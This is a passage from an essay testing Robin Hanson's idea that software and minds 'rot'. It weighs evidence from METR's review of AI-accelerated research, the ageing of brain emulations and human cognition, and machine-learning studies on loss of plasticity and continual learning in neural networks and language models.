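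The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If software rot were slowing AI development, we would expect signs that progress was getting harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether it covered anything like rot.

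This is evidence against the idea that rot is already holding AI research back. It is weaker evidence about foom, because Anthropic is a company of people and AIs building one model after another, not a single AI rewriting itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". A year is also a short time to look for rot, unless AI has greatly increased the number of changes.

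Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the speed of progress takes much more than twice as much research labour. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so she assumes that doubling its overall speed requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. In her simple model, the speed of algorithmic improvement is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of the computing power available for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

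The last adjustment, that ideas get harder to find, resembles rot but has a different cause. It affects everybody, and a new program doesn't bring the easy ideas back, whereas rewriting a rotten program solves the problem for a while. Somebody who saw AI progress slow down would need to know which of the two was responsible before counting the slowdown in Hanson's favour. Cotra herself expects that AI could speed up research more and more as it improves, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

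Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, or twice as much of both. A company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, cheap AI labour does not make everything in AI research cheap. The same may be true of building successors, in which case the fourth row of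 the table is more realistic than the third. In that row, changes become 100 times cheaper but rewrites do not, and the AI improves about 14 times as fast as the human programmers instead of 100 times.

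## Whether minds rot: brain emulations and neural networks

How often an AI would need to build a successor depends partly on whether its neural network rots along with the code around it. Hanson thinks minds rot too. His main example is the brain emulation, or "em", which is a good test case because it has no cells to age.

### How ems grow old

In a chapter of *The Age of Em* on how ems retire and die, Hanson (2016) repeats the argument from his 2012 post that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as experience adapts them to particular environments. He argues that after a few centuries of subjective time, an em can no longer compete with younger ems and has to retire.

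Hanson's estimates of how long an em stays useful vary. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he gives ems a useful career of perhaps one subjective century. He told the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that an em's mind would be too fragile to compete after roughly a century. These are guesses, since nobody has seen a human mind work for 200 years in a brain that stays young.

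Hanson expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed, so 100 subjective years would take about 37 days. He also expects the em economy to double about once a month. A typical em would therefore spend its whole career in an economy that doubled about once, while an em at human speed would see 1,200 doublings over 100 subjective years. Hanson expects slower ems' jobs to change before their careers end. If minds rot because they adapt to new conditions, slow ems should become inflexible after fewer subjective years than fast ones.

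Most ems would never get old, because they would be "spurs", copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson guesses that ems that continue for centuries would need to be replaced by copies of fresh scans of young humans. The first scans would destroy the brain and would be of people at the peak of their careers, but later ones would be of young people, who learn better.

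A young em needs training, but its owners only have to train it once. If training takes 30 subjective years and they then make 10,000 copies, that is about one subjective day of training per worker. They could also go back to an archived copy of an experienced em, though its skills might suit a job that no longer exists. Karl Hallowell, a reader of Overcoming Bias, suggested that designers who expect changes can keep a flexible base model. To get from a truck to a racing car, they would start again from the ordinary car. An archive of young scans would serve as the base model for the em economy.

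An em can retire cheaply by slowing down, because the cost of running it is roughly proportional to its speed. Slowing from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would cut that cost to about a thousandth. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, an em that could no longer support itself would face erasure unless it had investments to pay for a slow retirement. It might also archive itself and wake occasionally to see what had happened. Either way, it would depend on em civilisation remaining stable.

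In Hanson's own scenario, the economy doubles every month even though its workers' minds rot. This supports the objection that an AI could keep improving by building successors, as long as copying and training them is cheap. Rot would be a bigger problem for an emulation that wanted to live forever than for the economy.

### Could rot make the age of em last longer?

Hanson assumes that ems will be hard to redesign, and that people will be able to copy a brain without understanding it but will find only a limited set of useful tweaks. He guesses that the age of em might end when it becomes possible to redesign brains substantially. In *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, he adds that reaching this point could take longer if the new brains must first be made not to rot, which would prolong the age of em.

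The delay might be short in calendar time, because Hanson thinks the era may last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. According to Reason, he finds it plausible that the em economy could produce self-improving artificial superintelligence within that time. In the MIT interview, though, he says he does not know what will come next.

It is also unclear why redesigned brains would have to be free of rot. Ordinary ems rot, and the em economy replaces them. A redesigned brain that was twice as productive as an ordinary one and lasted just as long would presumably still outcompete it. Rot would delay the switch to redesigned brains only if they decayed much faster than ordinary ones, or if their owners couldn't restart them from a young copy.

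Rafal Smigrodzki, a member of the Extropy mailing list, thought that an em could simply keep its most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". He argued that brains are modular and organise themselves from a small number of principles, unlike old financial software, which people wrote in great detail by hand. As evidence, he pointed out that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass large parts of the nervous system, including the cerebellum, and move a limb.

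In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that one such result doesn't show that the brain is more modular than most software. He compared the task to working out a general financial system from dozens of old programs, given only their object code (the form the machine runs) and not the source code the programmers wrote. He also asked whether Smigrodzki believed in software rot at all.

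Hanson's argument is stronger. A device that reads movement signals needs to find a usable connection between the brain and a limb, but cleaning up a mind means separating a person's memories from the habits those memories helped form. However, neither Hanson nor Smigrodzki had direct evidence about whether that is possible, and Smigrodzki expected brain science to advance enormously before ems exist.

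### Why people become less flexible with age

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence declines with age, while crystallised intelligence lasts much longer. Hanson sees this as an example of rot. He told Callard on Minds Almost Meeting that software becomes inflexible even though its hardware is fine. He said the same is probably true of brains, because learning creates more and more interconnections.

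But there is an obvious biological explanation. Lemire notes that ageing brains lose neurons and connections, run short of important hormones and become inflamed, and that about a third of people who reach 90 have dementia. An AI would have none of these problems. A critic in the comments on Overcoming Bias added that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, although their tasks never change, and that physical and mental health in old age predict each other. If ageing damages cells everywhere else in the body, it would be strange for the brain's decline to have an entirely different cause.

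The reply was that it is far from obvious that ageing cells cause all human decline. This modest claim may be all that Hanson needs. Suppose that cell damage causes 95% of the decline people experience by the age of 80, and that learning causes the rest. The effect of learning would hardly matter to humans, but it could be serious for an em that worked for 300 years. In that case, however, human lives are too short to provide much evidence for his prediction.

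Another reader cited the observation, usually credited to the physicist Max Planck, that outdated scientific theories disappear only when their supporters die. The reader thought biological ageing didn't easily explain this, since fluid intelligence falls by an average of only five IQ points per decade. Someone answered that this adds up to 15 or 20 points between age 20 and age 50 or 60, while a top scientist may have only 10 or 15 points more than ordinary researchers. Older scientists also have an incentive to defend theories they have spent decades on. A commenter gave Einstein as a counterexample, because he rejected quantum mechanics but could still devise an argument that nearly stumped Niels Bohr.

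The Einstein example suggests that refusing to change one's mind is different from being unable to learn. Lemire similarly argues that people who can already make a living with what they know gain less economically from new skills, so the young tend to fill new fields. Ems would have the same incentive. If an old em failed to retrain because it had less to gain, an employer might wrongly conclude that its mind had rotted.

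A third possibility, proposed in a paper quoted on the blog MindBlog, is that the ageing of memory is an evolved continuation of development. On this view, the brain shifts its plasticity from the hippocampus to the cortex, so people get worse at quickly recording new details and better at fitting things into what they already know. If so, the change is neither damage nor a side effect of learning, and an em would go through it only if the emulation included the genetic processes that drive it.

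If learning causes minds to decline with age, people who learn more should decline faster, other things being equal. In *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, Martin Lövdén and colleagues (2020) reviewed the evidence on schooling and concluded that educated people start old age with better cognitive skills but decline at about the same rate as everybody else. This counts only slightly against Hanson, because years at school are a poor measure of how much a brain has had to adapt over a lifetime.

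Medicine might provide a better test. Lemire wrote in 2015 that strong evidence suggested doctors could stop or even reverse the physical damage within 20 years if progress stayed fast. If a treatment repaired an 80-year-old's cells without erasing any knowledge, and fluid intelligence returned to its youthful level, rot would explain little of the decline. The cleanest experiment would use ems. Researchers could start two copies of the same scan, give one varied work and the other an undemanding routine for a century, and then teach both an unfamiliar job.

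Lemire also considers the idea that an old mind slows down because it has more memories to search. He replies that people don't search everything they know, and that they forget what they rarely use. He learned the flute nearly 40 years earlier and doubts that what remains of that skill slows down anything else he does. When he learned a better way to check whether a number is divisible by seven, he almost forgot the old one. If forgetting removes old material that would otherwise get in the way, it might spare a mind some rot. Lemire expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

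### The argument about neural networks

The unnamed critic who defended the biological explanation also argued that artificial neural networks do not rot. Ordinary programs are hard to adapt because most small changes break them, so a programmer may have to go through many broken versions to get from one working version to another. In a neural network, a small change to the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, usually changes its behaviour only slightly. Training can therefore move it gradually from one task to another while it keeps working.

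The critic added that different tasks have something in common, so a network that reuses old knowledge should learn a new task faster than one that starts from scratch. If it doesn't, the fault is in the learning method, and a better method could fix it.

The reply accepted that networks have less architecture than ordinary programs, but said that they still have some and had not yet dealt with the kind of complex systems at issue. Humans are the best learners we know of, yet the systems they build still become fragile. The reply predicted that networks would have the same problem when they started to design their own architectures.

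This conflates the claim that networks produce software that rots with the claim that networks themselves rot. A network might do the first without the second, just as a programmer can write bad code and stay mentally agile. Networks have since learned to write large programs, so they now deal with complex systems of this kind, but whether those programs rot is weak evidence of whether the networks do.

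### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have since tested whether networks become harder to teach. Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs and is then trained to tell cars from lorries. It has lost plasticity if it learns the second task less well than a new network would, whereas it has forgotten if it can no longer recognise cats.

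Loss of plasticity matches Hanson's hypothesis more closely than forgetting does, because a system that loses plasticity has become harder to readapt. Forgetting resembles the fragility of a program in which a new feature breaks an old one. But a new network can forget too, so forgetting is a sign of rot only if it gets worse as training goes on.

The best-known experiments are by Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to distinguish a new pair of object types. The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly doubling its error rate. By then it did no better than a linear network, a much simpler system that can't learn useful features of its own.

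In another experiment, a larger network began with five categories of image and received five more at a time until it had 100. The researchers compared it with a network retrained from scratch at every stage. At first the experienced network did better, as the critic would have expected, but its advantage disappeared after about 40 categories, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The critic was therefore wrong to say that networks don't rot, at least under standard training, and Hanson's side had made the better prediction. But the causes look different from those of software rot. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to anything, its weights had grown large, and its remaining units had become less varied. None of these changes requires a growing body of content that depends on a fixed architecture. In the ImageNet experiment, the network didn't need to retain what it had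 learned from earlier tasks.

Dohare and colleagues also found a fairly simple remedy, which they called continual backpropagation. It modifies the usual training method, backpropagation, by continually replacing a small fraction of the least-used units with new ones. Each new unit began with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so adding it did not change the network's output. Networks trained this way stayed able to learn throughout the long series of tasks. Replacing a few little-used units at a time was enough, whereas the em economy replaces whole minds with fresh scans.

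This counts against Hanson's claim that nobody knows how to prevent rot at a reasonable cost. It also supports the critic's view that poor learning methods cause the rot. However, the tasks were simple, and the networks were tiny compared with today's language models. Keeping a network able to learn is also easier if it doesn't have to retain what it learned before.

### Continual learning in large language models

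Large language models usually learn new tasks much faster than untrained networks, because they can reuse what they learned in earlier training. This goes against Hanson's remark in *More Than Death, Fear Decay* that training an AI on one kind of problem tends to make it worse at learning a very different kind. But more training doesn't always make a model easier to adapt.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Jacob Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. One was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on 3 trillion. After both were further trained in the same way to follow instructions, the one trained on 3 trillion scored over 2% worse on several standard tests. The researchers concluded that long training had made the model more sensitive to any change in its weights.

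A system that works well but breaks more easily when modified is fragile in exactly Hanson's sense. This result is probably the best evidence for his hypothesis in language models, although the effect and the model were both small. The extra training also used more text of the same general kind, so the model didn't have to adapt repeatedly to new circumstances.

Other work has focused on forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could previously answer. Its score on the old questions fell by 89% when they allowed all the weights to change, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. With their own method, which changed only the parts of a special memory most relevant to the new facts, the model learned as much and its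 score fell by 11%.

In Hanson's terms, the third method adds content without changing the architecture. Programmers rely on modularity to do the same. The method works well for isolated facts, but a new way of reasoning might require changes throughout the network.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) studied skills rather than facts in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They had a model answer with an example of how to do the task in view, then trained it to answer the same way without the example. Because the model learned from its own answers, the training changed its existing behaviour less than ordinary training on other people's answers would. A single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

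That is progress against forgetting, but a handful of skills is too few to rule out a gradual loss of plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment with 100 categories, the experienced network outperformed the fresh one for the first 40.
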